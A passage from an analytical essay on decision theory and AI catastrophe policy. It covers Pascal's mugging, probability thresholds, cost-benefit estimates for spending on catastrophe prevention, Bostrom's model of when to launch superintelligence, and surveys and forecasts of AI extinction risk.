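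Under this rule, an analyst can end up disregarding a serious risk because it is split into small parts. A country might face 1,000 unrelated hazards, each with a 1-in-2-million chance per year of killing 10 million people. An analyst following the rule would disregard every one of them, although there is about a 1-in-2,000 chance that at least one will strike in a given year, and together they cause 5,000 expected deaths per year. The same could happen with a single danger if the analyst listed each way it might occur as a separate outcome.

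Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking a policy's outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. The 1,000 hazards now count, because the combined chance of losing 10 million people or more is well above the threshold. But the rule still changes sharply at the threshold. A chance of saving 10^80 people that falls just below it is no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above it, of saving one person. A gamble just above the threshold can also beat any sure good if its prize is big enough, so the rule still allows some very long shots.

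Smith defends ignoring chances below a threshold on the grounds that nobody can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so any decision rule must tolerate small errors. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would apply to the threshold itself, so if we may ignore a chance of ε, we may also ignore one of 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually a certainty.

Petra Kosonen objects that people who ignore small probabilities can end up paying for nothing. Suppose a project will go ahead only if a coin lands heads, and will then have a 1-in-600,000 chance of saving a billion people. Before the toss, its overall chance of success is 1 in 1.2 million, so an official who ignores chances below 1 in a million gives it no weight. She pays a small fee to swap it for a plan that will save one person if the coin lands heads. When the coin lands heads, the project's chance rises to 1 in 600,000, which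 is above her threshold, so she pays a second fee to swap back to the project she started with.

### Weighting risks and background uncertainty

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a cautious person give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. A single prize worth V with probability p has the value r(p) × V, where the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is p², the extinction project gets a weight of 10^−18 and a score of 0.1, so the medicine scores higher. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this does not avoid fanaticism unless value also has a limit. Here, the project scores higher again if more than 10^21 future lives are at stake.

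The same caution can count against preventing extinction at all. Richard Pettigrew has argued that a risk-averse person may prefer extinction, because a long future might contain enormous misery. Suppose that survival has a 60% chance of a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100, and that extinction is worth zero. The expected value of survival is 20. The risk-weighted value starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement of 200, weighted by 0.6²:

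−100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28

Extinction therefore ranks above survival. Survival ranks higher again if the chance of the good future is above about 71%, but nobody knows how to estimate that chance.

Tarsney's own approach requires only that people respect stochastic dominance. In the test example, the government would have to choose the project if its uncertainty about the rest of the universe were fat-tailed, with a spread of about a trillion lives (1,000 divided by 1 in a billion). If that uncertainty were much smaller, the government could choose either option. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks our real uncertainty about life elsewhere is wide enough to require many such gambles at odds of 1 in a billion, and probably at longer odds too. This approach avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it makes the choice depend on how uncertain we are about life on other planets.

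### Doubting the figures

The discussion so far takes the stated probabilities and stakes as given, but claims about enormous stakes are often wrong, and the largest deserve the most suspicion. One reason is what James Smith and Robert Winkler called the optimiser's curse. Someone who picks the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high. If 100 projects are each worth 10 and the estimates have a typical error of 5, the highest estimate will be about 22.

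The remedy is to pull each estimate towards what similar projects have achieved, and to pull unreliable estimates further. Suppose the values of past projects follow a normal curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. An analyst estimates that a new project is worth a million, with a standard error of a million. Combining this estimate with the past values by Bayes' rule gives the project an expected value of 10.00003. This works because the normal curve makes very valuable projects almost impossible. If project values have a fat tail, a huge estimate deserves more weight.

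The same reasoning can defeat the mugger if the chance that he is honest falls quickly enough as his promise grows. If the chance of receiving N days is 1/N², the expected reward is 1/N days, and a bigger promise makes the offer worse. Bostrom's Pascal reasoned this way about money but then mistakenly gave the mugger a single probability of keeping any promise, however large.

Yudkowsky doubted that the probability must always fall so fast. On one influential view, hypotheses with shorter descriptions are more likely, and a few symbols can describe 3^^^^3 people. He considered a penalty for hypotheses that would take vast computing power to simulate. But a similar penalty would favour the idea that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, and he did not think he had solved the problem. Some readers of his post suggested that paying the mugger is as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent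 them. Others replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and that with numbers this large, even a slight difference is enough to favour paying.

Scepticism is the most useful defence against an actual mugger, but it gives no reason to dismiss a small probability that rests on good evidence, such as a century of tide records.

### How other dangers limit the stakes

Preventing one catastrophe does not secure a vast future, because humanity must still survive many other dangers. Toby Ord, Tom Adamczewski and David Thorstad studied this with a simple model, which Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends. In the original model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and there is no value after extinction.

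Let W be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, gains v, and then faces the same prospects again:

W = (1 − r)(v + W)

so v + W = v/r, which is what surviving this century is worth. A programme that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. Its value is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk cancels out. Suppose a programme removes a tenth of this century's risk. If the risk is 20%, the chance of survival rises by two percentage points and the future beyond is worth five centuries. If the risk is 1%, survival rises by a tenth of a point and the future is worth a hundred centuries. Either way the programme is worth a tenth of a century, and even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one. (The earlier result, in which halving the hazard was worth more in a more dangerous world, was for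 a permanent reduction.)

This makes a large difference to the test example. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to last about 450 more years. At Kent's 100 million new lives a year, that is 45 billion lives, so a 1-in-a-billion chance of saving them is worth 45 lives in expectation. The medicine saves 1,000, so it has the higher expected value even without a cap or a threshold.

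The result depends on the danger never ending. If the risk is r this century and a lower s in every later century, surviving this century is worth v/s, and the programme is worth f × v × r/s. The table again assumes a programme that removes a tenth of a 20% risk.

| Risk in each later century | Value of the programme |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 centuries |
| 1% | 2 centuries |
| 0.01% | 200 centuries |

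The programme is also worth less the later the risk falls. If the risk stays at 20% for four more centuries before falling to 0.01%, the programme is worth 82 centuries instead of 200. If it stays at 20% for twenty centuries, the programme is worth only 2.4 centuries, because humanity will probably not survive until the safer period.

Muñoz Morán also varies how long a programme's effects last. In one example, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and the risk of extinction is 0.22% a year for the first century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year afterwards. Halving the risk for five years is then worth about 29 years of present value. If the risk stayed at 0.22% a year, the same reduction would be worth only 2.5 years.

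Growth in the value of successive centuries can also make prevention more valuable. If each century is worth v more than the last, the programme is worth f × v/r, which rises as the risk r falls.

Other hazards therefore rule out enormous stakes only if we are confident that they will persist. If there is even a 1% chance that humanity will soon become safe enough to enjoy Kent's 10^17 lives, the extinction project is worth about a million expected lives, which is again more than the medicine.

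### When a government chooses

Monton argues that maximising expected value makes sense over a long series of choices, but that one person's life is too short for the gains and losses to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, so even very unlikely gambles will succeed somewhere if enough people take them. A government makes more choices than one person but fewer than everyone combined. If it runs 1,000 unrelated programmes like the first worked example, each with a 1-in-400 chance of preventing a catastrophe, there is a 92% chance that at least one will succeed. If it funds 1,000 projects with 1-in-a-billion chances, there is only a 1-in-a-million chance of any success. Repetition therefore supports maximising expected value for the risks that governments usually handle, but not for probabilities as small as the mugger's. It also cannot make up for extinction,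 since there would be no later projects to offset the loss.

Governments also pool money and risks across citizens, which limits the stakes if they count only people alive today. In a country of 60 million people, the extinction project cuts each person's risk of death by 1 in a billion. At a VSL of $10 million, that is worth a cent to each citizen and $600,000 in total, compared with $10 billion for the medicine. Fanaticism becomes a problem for public spending only when analysts add vast numbers of future lives. Parfit gave good reasons not to ignore those lives, so leaving them out does not solve the problem.

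A government that wants to ignore tiny probabilities has to decide whose probability of harm counts. A pollutant might give each of 60 million people an independent 1-in-10-million chance of death, while a disaster might have a 1-in-10-million chance of killing them all.

| | Pollutant | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that anyone dies | 99.8% | 1 in 10 million |
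| Expected deaths | 6 | 6 |

If a threshold of 1 in a million applies to each person's risk, the government ignores both, even though the pollutant will almost certainly kill somebody. If the threshold applies to the whole policy, the government acts on the pollutant and ignores the disaster. The two are equally bad in expected value. The Dutch limit on individual risk differs because it caps the danger anyone may face without requiring officials to ignore risks below it.

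Whether a risk falls below a threshold depends on the period as well as the number of people. The naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century. The programme in the first worked example cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 20,000 each year, so an official who applied Buffon's threshold every year would value it at zero. Over the programme's 50 years the cut is about 1 in 400, far above the threshold. Dividing a risk among agencies has the same effect. If a hundred agencies each manage a hundredth of a 1-in-100,000 risk, each can ignore its share under a threshold of 1 in a million, although the whole risk is ten times the threshold. A government that wants a threshold would have to fix the group, the period and the list of causes in advance, because a ministry that can choose them afterwards can put the same danger above or below the threshold.

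## Cost-benefit estimates for preventing AI catastrophe

Analysts who count only people alive today are less vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, because the greatest possible loss is about 8 billion lives. They can value those lives with the same figures that agencies use for road safety. Two calculations of this kind support spending much more on preventing catastrophes, including those that AI might cause. But counting only people alive today can also justify accepting a large risk of extinction in return for AI's benefits.

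### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI to calculate that the risk of such a catastrophe over the next decade is about 1.85%. If everyone faces the same danger, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during that decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

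They propose a package of measures that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. The listed items come to about $320 billion. About $300 billion of this is for pandemics, and would pay for protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. Measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety and governance would each cost up to $10 billion.

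They assume that the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. Each American's own risk of death falls by less, about 1 in 1,800, because the catastrophe might kill only 5 billion people out of 9 billion. The benefit to the 330 million Americans is then

1/1,000 × 5/9 × 330 million × $7 million ÷ 1.07^10 = about $650 billion

With slightly different rounding, Shulman and Thornley get $646 billion. They deliberately chose inputs that count against the package. The $7 million is the lowest value of a statistical life (VSL) in the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and 7% is the higher of the two discount rates in Circular A-4. They also assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start of the decade and that the whole reduction in risk comes at the end. If both were spread evenly over the decade, the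 cost would have a present value of about $280 billion and the benefit about $890 billion.

| Change to the calculation | Benefit |
|---|---|
| None | $646 billion |
| Count only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion |
| Discount at 3% | $945 billion |
| Use the department's main VSL, $11.8 million | $1.1 trillion |
| Lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points | $3.2 trillion |
| Make the previous three changes together | $8.0 trillion |
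| Value each healthy year of life at $100,000 instead of using the VSL | $412 billion |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is the better estimate of how much the package would lower the chance of catastrophe. With their cautious inputs, it passes a cost-benefit test if the reduction is at least 1 in 1,600, or 1 in 1,300 if only Americans alive in 2025 count. They leave out benefits to other countries and any reduction in smaller disasters, both of which would help it pass.

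The total is of little use for judging the AI spending, however, because pandemic measures account for most of the cost and may be worth buying anyway. Those measures cost about $30 billion a year. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. The $10 billion for AI research has to be judged separately, and would be justified if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Although that reduction is small, the case for the spending still requires a reason to think the research would achieve it.

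### Should governments ignore the far future?

Some longtermists (people especially concerned with humanity's long-term future) would favour a policy that treats the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. Shulman and Thornley object to this policy without denying that future people matter. It would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government might have to raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, ban slightly risky technologies, and maintain sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Most citizens would stop supporting it. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what people will pay for their own safety, so the policies it supports rarely require them to give up much more than that.

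They also think governments would lose little by using the ordinary test. The best measures against extinction already pass it, and further measures add less because they overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it ends civilisation if it does. The total risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, and so would a monitoring network that halves the second. Once a government has one, adding the other cuts the risk by only a quarter of a point.

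Shulman and Thornley would also count whatever citizens may be willing to pay for the sake of later generations. If Americans would each pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges to help survivors rebuild. Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should try to persuade voters to pay more, but should not press governments to go beyond what voters will support.

This leaves the democratic argument open to Parfit's point that the majority may still be wrong. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the minister Andrew Leigh calls the unborn "unrepresented stakeholders" because they cannot vote, bargain or buy insurance. He also finds it hard to believe that additional worthwhile lives have no moral value. Shulman and Thornley can accept both points, since their claim is about what democratic governments can do. Their claim that the two policies would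 reduce extinction risk by almost the same amount is weaker. They support it with illustrations rather than estimates, and it is least convincing about how long to delay AI.

### Jones's estimate for AI alone

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares the danger from AI with Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in economic activity to limit a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. Many experts think AI poses at least as great a danger over the next decade or two. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. Spending that much would be justified only if it removed the whole risk.

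Jones, an economist at Stanford, therefore built a model of how much risk the money would remove. It has a single danger, which either kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period or never returns. Without any spending the risk is 1%. Half of this is beyond anyone's control, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. If the country spends a share s of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

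0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s)

If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones lowers this to about 120, because people will have ten fewer years left when the danger arrives and because he discounts at 1% a year. He uses the Ramsey rule to set η at 2, so each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. He gives no weight to future generations.

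With these inputs, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then varies the inputs.

| Change to the inputs | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The VSL is $5 million | 8.3% |
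| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Spending nothing was best when the risk was small, when little of it could be removed, or when money did little to remove it. For example, when the risk was 0.1% and every other input was at its starting value, the best level was zero.

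These percentages look too high by the paper's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs each person 1.58 years' income. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only 0.4 years' income if a life is worth 120 years' income. The likely cause is that, in the March 2025 working paper, the fall in risk reflects ten years of spending but the loss of welfare reflects only one. If the model counted the full cost, the best choice with Jones's starting inputs, which include a 1% risk, would be to spend nothing. With the other inputs unchanged, spending would be justified only if the risk were above about 2.4%. The best amount would be about 8% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. The simulations have the same problem. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in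 most cases.

He also makes a simpler argument without the model. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost $8,500 per person. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, this is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least about 1 in 1,200. Whether it would depends on how effective AI safety research is, which economists cannot work out from the value of life.

The two papers also differ greatly on how much spending would reduce the risk. Under Jones's starting assumptions, the first $400 billion would lower it by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction 20 times as large, although their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war. To make their figure plausible, they ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This thought experiment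 helps readers understand the estimate but provides no evidence for it.

### A danger ten or twenty years away

The discount rate matters much less here than for climate change. The table shows the benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package if the reduction in risk comes after ten years, as they assume, or after twenty.

| Discount rate | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,042 billion | $855 billion |
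| 3% | $945 billion | $703 billion |
| 7% | $646 billion | $328 billion |

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% divides the present value of a benefit by 1.6 if it arrives in ten years, by 2.6 if it arrives in twenty, and by about 14,000 if it arrives in 200. This can change the result in a close case. For example, the package fails the cost-benefit test at 7% if its benefit takes twenty years to arrive. But a factor of two or three is small compared with the disagreement about how much the spending would reduce the risk.

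For the same reason, these calculations depend little on whether it is acceptable to care less about later generations. Most of the people who would benefit are already alive, and many will still be alive in twenty years.

### What the value of a statistical life leaves out

Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from how people trade money against small risks of death, often around 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers each American's risk by 1 in 1,800 over a decade, which is not far above that. Jones's 1% risk is a hundred times larger. A VSL of $10 million implies that each person would pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk, but most people could not afford to. Jones's model partly allows for this because each further cut in consumption reduces welfare by more, but it still takes its VSL from studies of small risks.

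The VSL could also be too low here, because it is usually estimated from risks that would kill a person but leave their family and country intact. Many people would presumably pay more to prevent a disaster that would also kill their children. Shulman and Thornley add that death by famine or plague is worse than death in a car accident. The US Environmental Protection Agency and HM Treasury have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer on similar grounds.

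Even if the VSL is right, a limited budget may not cover every programme that passes a cost-benefit test. The package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves in expectation, before discounting. A government with cheaper ways to save lives should fund those first. Medical analysts often use stricter limits. The package just passes at $100,000 per healthy year of life, but at $50,000 its benefit falls to $206 billion, about half its cost. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and that analysts have used it since the 1990s without adjusting it for inflation. They think many of the individual measures would pass even at $50,000.

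The budget objection is much stronger against spending several per cent of GDP than against the AI research. Spending on that scale would displace a good deal of other public spending or private consumption, while research at $1 billion a year would compete with few other programmes.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Governments could also reduce the danger by slowing AI down, but people would then wait longer for its benefits. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when a society should continue rapid progress and when it should stop.

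Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year that people use it. They can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. They should continue as long as

growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of current consumption. With these numbers, people should stop once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. Suppose it starts at six times. As people get richer, an extra pound matters less to them, so they will give up more pounds for another year of life. How quickly they reach the limit depends on η.

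| η | Years of AI growth | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The first row closely matches a result Jones describes in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, in which people would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for a 50-fold rise in consumption. When η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. When η is 2 or more, welfare has an upper limit, and Jones finds that people should be far more cautious, even if AI makes growth explosive. In this example, with η at 2, a life of unlimited consumption is worth only a sixth more than a life today, so no amount of growth would justify a one-off risk above 1 in 7.

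Economists usually set η between 1 and 3, so their disagreement about how much an extra pound is worth to richer people can determine whether they would accept a 2% or a 33% risk of extinction. Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about η. In their debate over climate policy, a higher η weakened the case for protecting the future, but here it strengthens the case for caution because it lowers the value of the extra wealth people would gain by taking the risk.

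Jones finds that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, a result he calls surprising. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years without making them richer, a one-off risk of up to 50% would leave life expectancy at least as high as before, whatever the value of η. In this model, an extra year of life does not lose value the way an extra pound does.

### The cost of delay

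Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument much further. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligent AI could develop medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching the AI has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

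(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

The discount rate is important again here, because most of the benefit consists of years of life that are centuries away. Bostrom considers pure time preference, which has the same effect as adding to both yearly death rates if these are constant. At 3%, for example, the limit is

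1 − (1/1,400 + 0.03) / (1/40 + 0.03) = 44%

| Pure time preference | Highest acceptable risk, 1,400 years of life | Highest acceptable risk, 60 years of life |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 33% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 21% |
| 3% | 44% | 15% |
| 7% | 26% | 9% |

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. A government could instead wait while researchers make the AI safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by enough to outweigh the deaths in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 50% now and falls by a tenth each year. On Bostrom's assumptions about life expectancy, and with no pure time preference, the best plan is to wait about nine years, until the risk is 19%. With a pure time preference of 3% a year, the best plan is to wait about eleven years, until the risk is 15%. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts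 very high and safety research is slow. If life after launch would also be much better than life today, a higher rate of time preference can shorten the delay instead, because people are impatient for the improvement.

His model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that people have an average of 40 more years to live at a constant death rate, which means 1 in 40 of them, or 2.5%, die each year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. A one-year delay would therefore lose about a third as many lives as the model implies, so a smaller improvement in safety would justify it. The gap closes over longer delays as today's population ages.

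Bostrom generally favours developing AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, because researchers can learn more about a system's dangers once they have the finished system to study. He would launch early if safety tests go well and wait longer if they go badly. This plan assumes that the developer can contain the system while testing it and that competitors will wait too. Bostrom accepts that a pause could push development into military projects or less careful countries, and that a temporary ban might become permanent.

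Who gains from an early launch depends partly on age and health. An 85-year-old may have little to lose from a 20% risk of catastrophe and no time to wait for a lower one, while her grandchildren could wait decades. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching sooner, since many of them are old or sick. He acknowledges that grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but suggests that younger people's concern for their elders roughly cancels this out.

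Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would never agree to such a gamble. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom does consider people who value each additional year less than the last, and observes that few would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. But a person's aversion to gambling with her own life doesn't determine whether a company may gamble with everyone's. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent can be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than that, which is a further reason to care who decides.

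Haggstrom's other main objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this and says his results do not by themselves imply any particular policy. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and said other important factors would affect the best date.

Leaving out future people makes a much larger difference to the decision about when to launch a superintelligent AI than it did to the $400 billion package. Suppose a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The delay does people alive today more harm than good, because about 0.8% of them die while waiting for the AI. If nine later generations of the same size count equally, the delay saves the equivalent of 1% of a generation and becomes worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley may be right that voters and longtermists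 would fund much the same safety research, but the two groups could disagree by decades about the launch date.

### A minister's use of the argument

Leigh presented Jones's estimates in the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026. In the Australian Treasury's text of the lecture, he says that some versions of the model justify spending 1% of GDP a year without placing any value on future generations, and that the baseline figure is above 8%. (The 8% is the average from the simulations.) He also repeats the comparison with Covid, arguing that significant spending to prevent extinction should not seem fanciful after what countries gave up to limit deaths in the pandemic.

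Leigh focuses mainly on why governments spend so little. If one country makes AI safer, every country benefits, so each has a reason to let others pay. Companies can sell a more capable system, but much of the value of safety research goes to their rivals and the public. Politicians get little credit for a disaster that never happens. These reasons don't depend on Jones's percentages, and they would justify public funding for safety research even if the right amount were far below 1% of GDP.

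Leigh wants officials to ask how a new technology affects the hazard rate as well as jobs and growth. That would require them to treat the chance of extinction as something policy can change, instead of including it in a fixed discount rate. He suggests that Australia specialise in one part of the international work on AI safety, such as cyber security, biosecurity or testing, but does not say how much it should spend.

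## Where AI catastrophe probabilities come from and how laws use them

The spending calculations for AI all started from an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Dutch engineers could base their estimate on tide gauges, and physicists could derive a limit from cosmic rays. For AI, researchers have mostly asked people, and the answers depend heavily on whom they ask and how they word the question.

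### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from zero to 70%.

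AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts found people to invite.

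An analyst cannot use either median directly in an expected value calculation. The question has no end date, so the analyst must assume one to turn the answer into a yearly hazard. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year, and over twenty years about 0.5% a year. The question also combines extinction with a permanent loss of control that people might survive, so multiplying 10% by the world's population would overstate the expected deaths.

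The wording of a question can also change the answers a great deal. In the 2024 round, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2098. Portfolio says AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap between such similar milestones. The gap is good reason to doubt that a respondent who writes 10% would write the same figure if the question were slightly different.

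### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks more precise questions and also recruits superforecasters, people who have predicted ordinary political and economic events unusually well. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading each other. They still disagreed at the end, when the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

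FRI also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It put a similar question to a new panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The table combines the 2022 medians with the newer ones from FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
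|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' figure for 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice theirs in 2026. Different people answered each time, so this does not show that anyone changed their mind. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 rose tenfold, which is more striking because the later forecast covered about half as many years.

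A forecast of this kind already includes whatever the forecaster expects governments to do. FRI says some panel members expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Their low figures are therefore not a reason to reject such rules. An official who wants to know what a rule would achieve needs two forecasts, one assuming the rule is adopted and one assuming it isn't.

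Changing the definition of catastrophe can change the answer even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a late 2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged that if governments and companies carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But the study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and its list of risks included unemployment and environmental harm. A recession could do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone, so these estimates do not contradict FRI's 0.3%.

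### Why 1% is not Pascal's mugging

A 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people alive today would have an expected toll of 80 million deaths. That toll matters even without counting future generations, and a 1% risk is far above even Buffon's threshold for ignoring small probabilities. A programme that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would lower it by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, and safety regulators regularly deal with changes of that size. A programme that lowered the risk by only one in a billion would bring back the earlier problems with very small probabilities, however large the danger.

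This defence works only if the 1% has some basis. The mugger's victim went wrong by relying on a probability he had made up.

### The case against the numbers

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these estimates have no such basis. A forecaster could base a probability on how often similar events have happened, on a well-tested theory, or on a record of accurate forecasts about similar questions. In their view, none of these is available for extinction by AI. There is no record of an earlier species building its own successor, and no theory of AI comparable to the physics behind the collider reviews.

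A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities, partly because of how forecasts are scored. A common method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who said 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001 and one who said 0.01% gets 0.00000001, a difference of about 0.0001. Putting the chance of rain at 30% instead of 20% on a day that stays dry adds 0.05 to the penalty, about 500 times as much. A superforecaster can therefore have an excellent record that provides no evidence that she can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% one.

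Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a stranger's hunch does not qualify. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are worth adopting whether the risk is large or negligible.

Other critics object that the claims cannot be tested. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Some who give figures concede part of this. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).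 A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60% to 80%, some respondents thought it low, and others said too little was known to estimate it (summarised in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

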